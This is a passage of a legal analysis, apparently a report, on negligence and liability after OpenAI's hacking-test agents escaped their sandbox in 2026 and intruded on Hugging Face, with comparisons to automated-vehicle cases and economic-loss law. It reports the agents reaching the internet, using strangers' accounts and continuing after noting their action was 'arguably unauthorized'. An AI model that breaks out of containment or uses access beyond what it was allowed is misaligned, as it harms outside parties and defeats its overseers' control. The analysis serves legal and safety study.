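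The degree of negligence matters because the two companies' contract caps CrowdStrike's liability. CrowdStrike's lawyer has said any damages would be in the "single-digit millions", whereas Delta puts its losses at around $500 million. A finding of gross negligence may be Delta's best chance of recovering more than the cap.

Delta still has to prove its allegations, which Ellerbe had to assume were true when she ruled. She dismissed other parts of the case. In 2025, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York also let negligence and gross negligence claims proceed against the internet company Cloudflare over its security for a cryptocurrency platform. So a well-drafted claim of gross negligence over bad security can survive an early challenge, but neither ruling shows that it will succeed at trial.

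According to *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of CrowdStrike's annual report, the Delta case was still in discovery in March 2026, with each side obtaining evidence from the other. By then CrowdStrike had recorded about $178 million in expenses from the outage and related legal matters over two financial years, after expected insurance payments. A developer accused of gross negligence can therefore face large costs long before anyone decides whether it was grossly negligent.

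OpenAI's position is better than CrowdStrike's as Delta describes it, because OpenAI says it had tested its sandbox. But the idea of testing on one computer also supports restarting with a small batch of agents. Agents reached the internet within hours of the restart, so even a one-night trial might have exposed the problem. A small batch has fewer chances of finding a way out, though, so a clean result could have given OpenAI false confidence.

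### An experiment that got out of control

In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted to show that the network's security was poor, not to damage it. He designed the program to use little computing power and to check whether a machine already had a copy. Because administrators could fake a "yes", he made the program copy itself anyway one time in seven when it got that answer. This was far too often, and copies piled up until computers at universities, military sites and medical research centers crashed. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the program, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

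A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which then applied to anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused at least $1,000 in losses. Morris argued that the government also had to prove that he intended the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York held that proof of intentional access was enough. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

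Congress has since rewritten the damage provisions. They now cover:

- knowingly transmitting a program, code or command and thereby intentionally causing damage;
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and recklessly causing damage;
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and causing damage and loss, even without recklessness.

Morris and OpenAI each ran an experiment whose precautions failed, and each caused harm they did not want. But Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to attack only the targets inside its test. The two provisions that cover unintended damage still require intentional access, so the *Morris* decision does not help a prosecutor who can prove only that OpenAI was reckless about its agents breaking out of the test. Zick, a lawyer at Foley Hoag, points out that nobody at OpenAI intended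 to hack Hugging Face and that negligence may fit better.

A prosecutor might look for the missing intent in the agents' records. OpenAI says one agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" during the attack on Hugging Face. A human employee who wrote that and continued would be in serious legal trouble. But the law attributes intent to a company through the people who act for it, and treating a software agent's reasoning as the company's own would greatly extend that rule.

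The case would be different if someone at OpenAI had known that agents were using strangers' accounts and had deliberately let them continue, but OpenAI's description of events does not show that anyone did.

Victims can also sue under the same act, but only for a violation of it, and Congress excluded claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. A company injured by someone else's careless test would therefore probably have to sue under ordinary negligence law.

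### Grading the restart of 7 July

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the package store. That decision is probably the strongest basis for claiming something worse than ordinary negligence.

The argument for recklessness is that OpenAI ran the same kind of test again after its responders had discovered the takeover and traced the alert of 27 June to ExploitGym. It ran the new test with its filters off and without the software that it used elsewhere to read agents' reasoning. A claimant would say that the danger was obvious by then and that OpenAI could easily have waited a few more days, launched fewer agents or assigned someone to read their records. Skipping all of these precautions could look like the indifference that the Restatement (Third) describes. The missing filters are weaker evidence of recklessness, because OpenAI had a good reason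 to turn them off.

OpenAI's best defense is that it acted on the warning. It repaired the store and reported the flaw before the restart, and the agents later escaped through a different flaw. A claimant would therefore find it hard to allege a "want of even scant care" and would have to argue that the restart was an extreme departure from ordinary care.

A jury could see OpenAI's repairs as similar to the gym's maintenance of its machines in *Grebing* if it thinks the takeover was a warning about a faulty store. But if it thinks the takeover was a warning that these agents look for security holes, the restart looks more like *Jimenez*, where the gym had left a specific danger in place.

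OpenAI also says that the wider implications of the message board and the internet access "were not yet understood" when the tests resumed. This would be a strong defense to punitive damages, because a company cannot consciously disregard a danger that its decision-makers have not recognized. It would be a weaker defense to recklessness, since knowing facts that make the danger obvious can be enough. It would help little against a claim of ordinary negligence, which depends on what a reasonable developer would have understood.

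OpenAI could also argue that it was not reckless under California's definition, because people who believed they had closed the hole would not have thought an attack on an outside company highly probable. As far as the public record shows, they also did not know of any earlier such attack by OpenAI's agents.

A claimant could use Barbier's reasoning to argue that the errors should be considered together: the advice to let the June run continue, the lack of monitoring, the quick restart and the number of agents. California courts would not have to follow a ruling about the Clean Water Act, but the approach suits a case in which no single decision looks outrageous.

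On the public evidence, I think the case for ordinary negligence is strong and the case for gross negligence is good enough to put to a jury. Recklessness is possible but unproved, and nothing published so far comes close to clear and convincing evidence of malice.

OpenAI's internal records could change that assessment. The outside review cannot settle it, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Both June warnings and the repairs fall outside those dates. The most important facts would be:

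- what the person who approved the restart had read about the alert of 27 June and the activity in May;
- whether anyone asked for a delay, more monitoring or a smaller launch, and why others refused;
- whether staff tried to break into the rebuilt store before trusting it;
- whether anyone had noticed, before the approval, that the rebuilt store had rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses;
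- how often OpenAI had already lost control of its agents.

The complaint bears on the last of these. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's opening pages do not give dates for those incidents. If many of them happened before 7 July and the people in charge knew about them, OpenAI would find it much harder to claim it had not understood the danger. If most happened later, or if staff found them only by searching old records after the attack, they would be weak evidence about the restart.

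The most damaging evidence would probably be a refused request for a precaution. Suppose an engineer wrote on 6 July that the agents would look for another way out and asked for a week to separate the package stores, and a manager replied that the results could not wait. That exchange would show that the manager knew of the risk and of an available precaution, and chose to go ahead. If the manager had real authority over company policy, the exchange could also support punitive damages. But if the records show that the engineers discussed the risk, tested the repaired store and honestly concluded that it would hold, OpenAI may have been wrong without being reckless.

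## How fault was judged when automated vehicles injured people

No court has yet judged an AI laboratory for a model's break-out, but prosecutors, regulators and juries have judged companies whose automated cars hurt people. Those cases are a close comparison because the developers knew their learning system would sometimes fail and put it near people who had not agreed to the risk.

The car cases differ from the July attack in two important ways. Developers choose to test cars in public, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay in a sandbox. Cars kill and injure people, while the agents took data and credentials.

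### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system was following a test route in Tempe, Arizona, with an Uber operator in the driver's seat. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, studied the crash for 20 months. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It labeled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later a bicycle, switching several times. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions,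 so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, even though its operators routinely encountered them and their training covered them.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the system gave no alert when it began. When the second ended, the software could not prevent the collision within the braking limits Uber had set, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard if that would only soften the impact.

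The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber's setup disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. By December 2018, Uber and Volvo had solved both problems and could run the systems together.

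That left the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She was looking down toward the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting.

Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 operators on camera breaking its ban on phones. It retrained nine and fired nine. About five months before the crash, it also cut each car's crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two. Uber's testing division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in that field.

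The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors and traced them to an "inadequate safety culture". It also listed Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's weak oversight. This ranking is somewhat at odds with the NTSB's own finding that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. If developers could have known that, relying on one person as the last safeguard was arguably a more basic mistake than the operator's inattention.

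Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He wrote that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place", which is close to the legal rule that a defendant need only foresee the general kind of harm. But the NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in damages suits over the accidents they cover. Herzberg's family would have needed other evidence to prove the same facts.

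### Charges for the driver, none for Uber

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighboring county. In a March 2019 letter, that county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The letter gives no reasons, and Polk wrote it eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report. It is a poor precedent for developers because nobody can tell whether Polk thought Uber had been careful or only that its carelessness was not criminal.

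Polk sent back the case of the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, and recommended an expert analysis of what Vasquez could have seen. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The conviction could later drop from a felony to a misdemeanor, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in an Arizona law journal.

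Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing program, according to Fortune (2019). Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether Uber had tested its cars negligently.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

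Cruise might have been able to blame the other driver for the first impact, but the dragging came from its own software. Cruise left the dragging out when it described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, reports that in a video call the day after the crash, Cruise employees gave a summary without the dragging and tried to play a recording that showed it, but technical trouble cut off that part. The written report that afternoon also omitted the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the report then or in a follow-up report ten days after the crash.

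The penalties were mostly for this account:

- **The crash and the account:** California took away Cruise's permit to run driverless cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted its operations.
- **The account alone:** NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year’s pedestrian crash* (2024). California's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500 over an alleged cover-up, as Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports. Cruise also admitted to a federal crime and paid a $500,000 fine.

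Federal prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case for three years if Cruise cooperated, set up a safety compliance program and reported on the program annually. They gave the company credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings and parting with the employees responsible.

The omission was therefore a crime even though the regulator had the video. A laboratory that gives investigators thousands of agent transcripts could similarly face legal consequences for a misleading summary of them.

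### Benavides v. Tesla, 2025

Tesla's case concerned a product already on sale. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control a car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

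McGee settled a separate suit, according to Fortune (2025). The plaintiffs' case against Tesla relied on foreseeable misuse, the idea that a manufacturer should design for the mistakes users can be expected to make. They said Tesla should have stopped Autopilot from working on roads it was not designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but sent the design claims to a jury. According to the defense law firm WSHB, she thought a jury could find that stricter limits on where Autopilot worked were feasible and might have reduced such misuse.

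In Benavides, Tesla blamed the driver. This defense had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the person suing was a driver who had been drinking. Benavides was the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment Opinion*. It is therefore the closer comparison for Hugging Face, which also had no control over the system that harmed it.

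In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The design claims did not require proof of carelessness, so the 33% is not a finding of negligence. Florida, however, allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Bloom had let the jury consider them because there was enough evidence that Tesla knew of dangers in Autopilot (Bolado, 2025, *Tesla To Face Punitive Damages Claim At Trial Over Fla. Crash*).

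The sum is still in dispute. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce its total from $243 million to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the limit is three times the full $129 million in compensation, according to Michigan Public (2025). That would put the cap at $387 million, too high to reduce the award.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in August 2026. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber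 of Commerce (2026) objects to what it sees as a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. Much the same argument, based on industry custom, failed in *The T.J. Hooper*.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages have no basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This is not very persuasive by itself, because a percentage of fault compares the parties' roles in one crash, while punitive damages depend on what the company knew and how it behaved. A company with a minority share of the fault could still have ignored a danger it knew about. The group's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, matters more to the appeal.

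### Who paid, and for what

| | Uber | Cruise | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier warnings | Operators using phones, and pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks | None in the prosecutors' account | Earlier Autopilot crashes, and a 2017 NTSB request for better checks on driver attention |
| Monitoring | Cameras that supervisors rarely checked, and one operator instead of two | Sensors that missed the woman under the car | Attention checks that the jury apparently found inadequate |
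| Candor | Gave investigators extensive data | Left the dragging out of its reports | Plaintiffs suggested at trial that it had deleted crash data |
| Who bore the blame | The operator, in the criminal case | A human driver for the first impact, Cruise for the dragging and the reports | The driver 67%, Tesla 33% |
| Result for the company | A settlement and the end of its Arizona tests | A lost permit and about $2.1 million in fines | A $243 million judgment, under appeal |

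The suggestion about deleted data comes from Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), which links it to the punitive award.

In both Arizona and Florida, the driver took most of the official blame, but the companies fared very differently. One reason is that a prosecutor has to decide whether to charge a company, whereas a civil jury can divide the fault between the company and the driver. Uber also avoided a jury by settling. Its record of earlier warnings and unused precautions might have looked as bad to jurors as Tesla's did.

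The judgment against Tesla is about 115 times Cruise's fines, but the fines punished false or incomplete reports, while the judgment includes compensation for a death and a serious injury. Neither amount helps much in estimating what a laboratory would owe for an intrusion that physically injured no one.

### Lessons for a laboratory's internal tests

The NTSB's reasoning about the Volvo's brakes applies almost directly to hacking tests. The NTSB accepted that Uber had technical reasons for switching the brakes off, but criticized the company for doing so "without replacing their full capabilities". OpenAI had a good reason to turn off its filters, so a court should ask what protection it put in their place.

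Uber rarely checked its cameras, much as OpenAI left monitoring software off its hacking tests. OpenAI's position is better in that an alert did reach its staff in June, but worse in that they let the run continue.

A laboratory should also be wary of relying on a person to watch its agents. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer. At the rate Anthropic found in its own tests, someone reading the records would read about 47,000 runs for each incident, and few people could stay alert for that long. Automated alarms help, but staff can become complacent about those too if most are false.

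Tesla's case supports relying on technical limits rather than instructions. Uber's system would start only on mapped routes, so at least in a test fleet, software could restrict where a car drove itself. The equivalent for a hacking test is a network with no path to the internet.

Uber also restarted more cautiously than OpenAI. It waited nine months, then tested on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph with two people in each car. Before the crash, it had tested on an 11-mile loop at up to 45 mph with one person in each car. A death justifies a much longer pause than the takeover of a package store, but OpenAI could easily have restarted on a smaller scale, as Uber did.

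Prosecutors' treatment of Vasquez is less relevant, because a test with tens of thousands of agents has no equivalent of a safety driver. An on-call engineer who misreads an alert may be partly to blame, but did not choose the number of agents or design the sandbox. More of the responsibility should therefore fall on the company and the managers who made those choices.

Developers of automated vehicles eventually have to expose strangers to some risk, because closed tracks cannot reproduce everything a car will meet. A hacking test on practice targets gains nothing from access to a stranger's servers, so a laboratory has less excuse for exposing outsiders. However, Uber knew that its cars would pass pedestrians every day, whereas OpenAI had built a barrier to keep its agents away from outsiders. The danger was more obvious on the road, at least until OpenAI's agents started getting past that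 barrier in May.

Arizona had let Uber test automated vehicles without submitting a safety plan. The NTSB recommended that the state require developers to submit plans for preventing crashes and dealing with inattentive operators, and that experts review each plan before the state grants a permit. California's SB 53 does not require a company to get such approval before it starts a hacking test.

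## Which victims and which losses the duty covers

The car cases involved deaths and serious injuries, which negligence law compensates most readily. Victims of a break-out are more likely to lose money, data and working time, and some of them may have no claim even if the test was plainly careless. Courts limit such claims mainly through duty. If a developer owes a company no duty to protect it from a certain kind of loss, the company cannot recover that loss in negligence, however foreseeable it was.

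### The factors in Rowland v. Christian

*Rowland v. Christian* (1968) concerned a faulty faucet that badly injured a guest's hand. The Supreme Court of California used the case to list the considerations that can justify an exception to the general duty of care. Justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar restated seven of them in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). They apply as follows to a company whose servers an agent enters during a test:

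- **Foreseeability of harm to the claimant:** a developer that launches hacking agents can foresee that a stray one will attack somebody's computers, even if it cannot guess whose.
- **Certainty that the claimant suffered injury:** server records can prove an intrusion. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events. The cost is harder to prove.
- **Closeness of the connection between conduct and injury:** the developer's own agents entered the servers, so the connection is close.
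- **Moral blame:** the developer knows about the danger and controls the test, while the outsider knows nothing about it.
- **Preventing future harm:** a duty gives developers a reason to build better sandboxes, which outsiders cannot do for them.
- **Burden on the defendant and consequences for the community:** ordinary care does not forbid testing, but fear of damages could discourage some useful tests.
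- **Availability, cost and prevalence of insurance:** this is hard to judge while insurers are still deciding whether to cover AI-driven incidents.

Most of these favor a duty to the hacked company, but the court does not decide by counting them. It also presumes a duty only for traditional harms, such as physical injury to a person or property. Liability in negligence for purely financial harm is "the exception, not the rule".

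### The gas leak at Porter Ranch

Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's person or property. If a careless driver crashes into a bakery and destroys the oven, the baker can claim for the oven and for the sales lost until it is replaced. If the driver instead crashes farther down the road and the police close the street, the baker may lose just as many sales but usually has no claim.

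In October 2015 natural gas began leaking from an underground storage site near Porter Ranch, a Los Angeles neighborhood of about 30,000 people. The leak lasted four months, and about 15,000 people moved away temporarily. Local businesses, including a martial arts center and a day care, lost customers and sued the gas company for lost income. None of them claimed injury or property damage.

The trial judge let the case proceed, reasoning that companies will spend too little on precautions if they do not have to pay the full cost of accidents. The Supreme Court of California unanimously disagreed, even though it had to assume at that stage that the company had been careless.

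The court's main concern was where liability would stop. The plaintiffs wanted to represent every business within five miles of the leak, but Cuéllar saw no good reason to pay a shop 4.9 miles away and not one 5.1 miles away. Suppliers and employees had also lost money. The court feared that unlimited claims could discourage useful activities, and noted that a business can insure its own income more easily than a defendant can insure against everyone's losses.

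The main exception is a "special relationship", in which the defendant mishandles a transaction intended to benefit the claimant. For example, a restaurant could sue a contractor who was late renovating its premises, even though the landlord had hired the contractor. The exception probably does not cover Hugging Face, because OpenAI, though a customer, was not running its hacking test for Hugging Face's benefit.

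The court had reservations about its rule. Horvitz & Levy's *Supreme Court caps gas company's liability for Aliso Canyon leak* (2019) reports that the court called it the "least-worst" option, and Public Justice, a group that campaigns for access to the courts, quotes the court's suggestion that the legislature might be able to do better. In a footnote, the court also left open whether the same line-drawing problems exist "in cyberspace".

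Most states follow a similar rule. New York's highest court rejected claims by Manhattan shops that lost trade when part of an office tower collapsed and closed the surrounding streets. New Jersey is the main exception. Its supreme court let an airline sue a railroad over a fire that shut the airline's terminal for 12 hours, because the railroad had particular reason to expect harm to an identifiable group that included the airline.

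### A virus that escaped from a laboratory

The English case *Weller & Co v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1965) is closer to a break-out. A virus allegedly escaped from a research laboratory and infected nearby cattle. The authorities closed the local livestock markets, and a firm of auctioneers lost the commission it would have earned there.

Mr Justice Widgery assumed, for argument's sake, that the laboratory had been careless and could have foreseen the auctioneers' loss, but he still ruled against them. The laboratory owed its duty to anyone whose person or property the virus might injure, which meant the owners of cattle, and the auctioneers owned nothing that could catch the disease.

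On this reasoning, Hugging Face resembles a farmer whose herd caught the virus, and a company that could not reach its models on Hugging Face for a day resembles the auctioneers. But if agents slip malicious code into a popular model and thousands of companies install it, each of those companies is also in the farmer's position, because its own systems are infected. The rule therefore denies compensation mostly for interruptions of service, and it may matter less in the worst case, when the damage spreads from one computer to another.

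### Sorting the losses from a break-out

The table gives the likely position in a negligence claim under California law. No California court has yet applied these rules to a break-out.

| Loss | Example | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged systems | Agents delete files or alter software | Good, if the court treats software and data as property that can suffer physical injury |
| Investigation and clean-up | Staff trace the agents and replace credentials | Fairly good if the systems were damaged, doubtful if the agents only looked around |
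| Stolen data | Agents copy private code | Uncertain, because the owner still has the original |
| Downtime at the hacked company | Servers go offline for repair | Fairly good if the downtime follows from damage |
| Customers' lost business | A customer cannot use a hosted model | Poor, unless the agents also damaged the customer's own systems |

Whether the duty covers a loss depends largely on whether the intrusion injured property. In *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that a former employee's mass emails to Intel's staff were not a trespass to Intel's computers because they neither damaged the computers nor impaired their operation. Agents with administrator control interfere with a system far more than unwanted emails do, but an agent that only reads and copies files may not impair the system's operation.

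Courts in insurance disputes have disagreed about whether losing data or software counts as property damage. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona treated the loss of a computer's programming as physical damage, in a case involving the distributor Ingram Micro. Three years later a federal appeals court, applying Virginia law in a case about America Online, held that software and data were not tangible property. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither decision settles what a developer owes to a stranger.

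In the July attack, the agents did little damage. They modified one private repository, but most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). A Hugging Face employee said the agent had made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. The lack of damage complicates Hugging Face's legal position, because the company had to search its systems whether or not the agents had broken anything. Staff worked around the clock, and Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens. Replacing a token costs each user little, but the total across a large platform could be substantial, and almost all of it is pure economic loss.

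California's computer-crime statute is more generous about investigation costs, letting the owner of a computer recover reasonable spending on checking whether an intruder altered or damaged anything. But the intruder must have acted knowingly, which is hard to prove against a company whose agents did something it had not asked for.

### The opposite view in data-breach cases

Pennsylvania's supreme court took a broader view of financial loss in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Thieves had stolen the names, Social Security numbers and bank details of about 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a hospital group, and used some of the data to file false tax returns. The employees said UPMC had failed to take basic precautions such as encryption. The lower courts rejected the claim, partly because the losses were purely economic.

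The supreme court reversed. UPMC had required its employees to hand over the information and stored it on internet-connected computers, so it had created the risk and owed them reasonable care. The court also held that a claimant can recover purely financial losses in negligence if the duty exists independently of any contract.

Other courts have been less willing to find a duty. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Chicago rejected claims against Schnucks, a supermarket chain, by banks that had reimbursed customers and replaced cards after hackers stole card data from the chain. The court predicted that neither Illinois nor Missouri would recognize such a duty to the banks, which already had contracts governing card losses.

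In *Dittman*, the duty fell on the company that held the data, so a user whose private files OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face could cite the case more easily against Hugging Face than against OpenAI. To use it against OpenAI, the user would have to rely on the wider principle that someone who creates a risk must take care to control it.

However, data breaches suggest an answer to California's worry about endless claims. A stolen file contains a definite list of people, and server logs usually show whose systems an agent entered. A court could extend the duty to those companies' investigation costs without extending it to everyone who does business with them. That boundary would be much clearer than a five-mile radius around a gas leak. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would go further and cover economic injury when a model behaves much like a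 serious human wrongdoer.

### Hugging Face's decision not to sue

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Delangue asked OpenAI for the $100 million in computing power and a full public record of the agents' actions. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither request.

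On 31 July Delangue said Hugging Face would not take legal action "at this time". It made this decision because, as a start-up of 200 people, it had neither the money nor the time to seek compensation in court, according to La Télé's *Une ONG poursuit OpenAI après le piratage de Hugging Face* (2026). Two days later, he called for changes to American law to deal with such attacks, according to AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), published by New Vision.

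No suit by Hugging Face had become public by early December 2026, more than four months later, but the company still has time to file one. A victim generally has three years to sue under California's computer-crime statute, and two or three years to bring a negligence claim, depending on how a court classifies the loss.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September, seven weeks before California did, in what La Télé describes as the first known case over the summer's AI break-outs. OpenAI's agents had not touched LASST's computers. The group says its injury is the "dozens of hours" its staff diverted to briefing regulators and the public about the attack on Hugging Face, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

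This has some legal support. LASST is suing under California's unfair-competition law, and in 2023 the Supreme Court of California held that an organization can sue under that law if it diverted staff time to counter a business's unfair practice. But LASST wants a court order to prevent further intrusions, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the "obvious potential plaintiff", had not. He attributed Hugging Face's decision not to sue to "structural reasons", which he did not specify.

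### What a missing claim does to deterrence

A developer that expects to pay for only part of the harm has less reason to prevent it. In the earlier example, a two-week pause was worth its $3 million cost because it cut the probability of a $20 million intrusion by 20 percentage points. Now suppose the hacked company bears $5 million of the loss and its customers bear the other $15 million, which they cannot recover.

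If the hacked company always sues and wins in full, the pause reduces the developer's expected damages by 20% of $5 million, or $1 million. If only one victim in five sues, the reduction is $200,000. In both cases, a developer that cared only about damages would skip a pause that a careful developer would make.

When victims don't sue, the incentive to take expensive precautions, such as long pauses or rebuilding a test environment, weakens much more than the incentive to take cheap ones. If stopping a test for a few hours costs $50,000 and lowers the probability of an intrusion by 10 percentage points, it still pays for itself when only one victim in five sues, because it saves the developer $100,000 in expected damages. The missing claims therefore do not explain why a developer would fail to act on an alarm.

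An intrusion can cost a developer more than damages. The state can seek penalties whether or not the victim sues, and Fortune (2026) described the affair in August as a public-relations crisis that was costing OpenAI millions. But bad publicity can deter a developer only if the public hears about the incident. Fortune also noted that OpenAI's agents had entered four other services, about which OpenAI had disclosed few details.

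Lawsuits could ease this problem or make it worse. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks. Anthropic found its own incidents only by searching old test runs, and a company worried about claims might prefer to avoid such searches.

If Hugging Face never sues, its case will leave the next victim unsure whether California's duty covers the cost of investigating an intrusion that broke almost nothing. An insurer could still take the question to court, because an insurer that pays a victim's losses can usually sue the wrongdoer in the victim's place, and it is much better equipped for a long lawsuit than a start-up of 200 people.

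## Liability without proof of carelessness

An insurer that sued OpenAI in Hugging Face's place would still have to prove that OpenAI was careless. That requirement can leave a victim uncompensated if the developer took every reasonable precaution and still lost control of its agents. It can also do so if the developer was careless but no outsider can prove it, because the developer controls the records and the sandbox and employs the witnesses. Hugging Face knows a lot about what went wrong inside OpenAI only because OpenAI published a report and let reviewers in, and the developer in the next case may do neither.

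In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders. Courts faced much the same question when companies began testing large rockets.

### A rocket test and a ruined well

In May 1962 Lockheed Propulsion test-fired a rocket motor on land it owned in California's Potrero Valley. It was reputedly the largest solid-fuel motor anyone had tested. Lockheed's land bordered Raymond and Thelma Smith's ranch on three sides. The Smiths had asked the company to call off the test, but its lawyer refused, promising that Lockheed would take care of any damage. The motor ran for 132 seconds, and 80 minutes later the Smiths' well water turned muddy. The well's casing had sheared 95 feet down. An appraiser put the ranch's value at $206,000 with the well and $60,000 without a water supply.

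The Smiths sued, and the trial judge ended the case before it reached the jury. The California Court of Appeal agreed in *Smith v. Lockheed Propulsion Co* (1967) that the Smiths had no evidence of negligence. Their expert thought a heavier test stand would have reduced the vibrations, but nobody had shown that prudent engineers would have built one. Jurors could not decide that for themselves, because ordinary people have no experience of testing rockets.

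The Smiths were in effect relying on res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". This doctrine lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto someone's head, the victim does not have to show what the warehouse staff did wrong. The court said the doctrine applies only if past experience suggests that such an accident probably results from negligence and that the defendant is probably responsible. Past experience did not suggest that damage to a well from a rocket test probably results from negligence.

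A company that traced an intrusion to a developer's agents could easily show who was responsible, since the developer chose the model, built the sandbox and ran the test. It would have more trouble showing that such intrusions usually result from negligence. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior gives an easier example, in which a court may reasonably infer fault just from the fact that an automated car ran a red light. But people have a century of experience with cars and traffic lights, and in early July 2026 nobody had comparable experience with hacking agents.

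There is more experience to draw on now, and whether it suggests carelessness depends on how the agents got out. A careless mistake is a natural inference when agents reach the internet because someone misconfigured a test, as happened in several of the incidents developers disclosed over the summer. The inference is much weaker when they escape through a flaw that even the software's maker did not know about.

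### Ramakrishnan's two proposals

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, wants negligence to remain the main rule for AI developers but would extend it in two ways.

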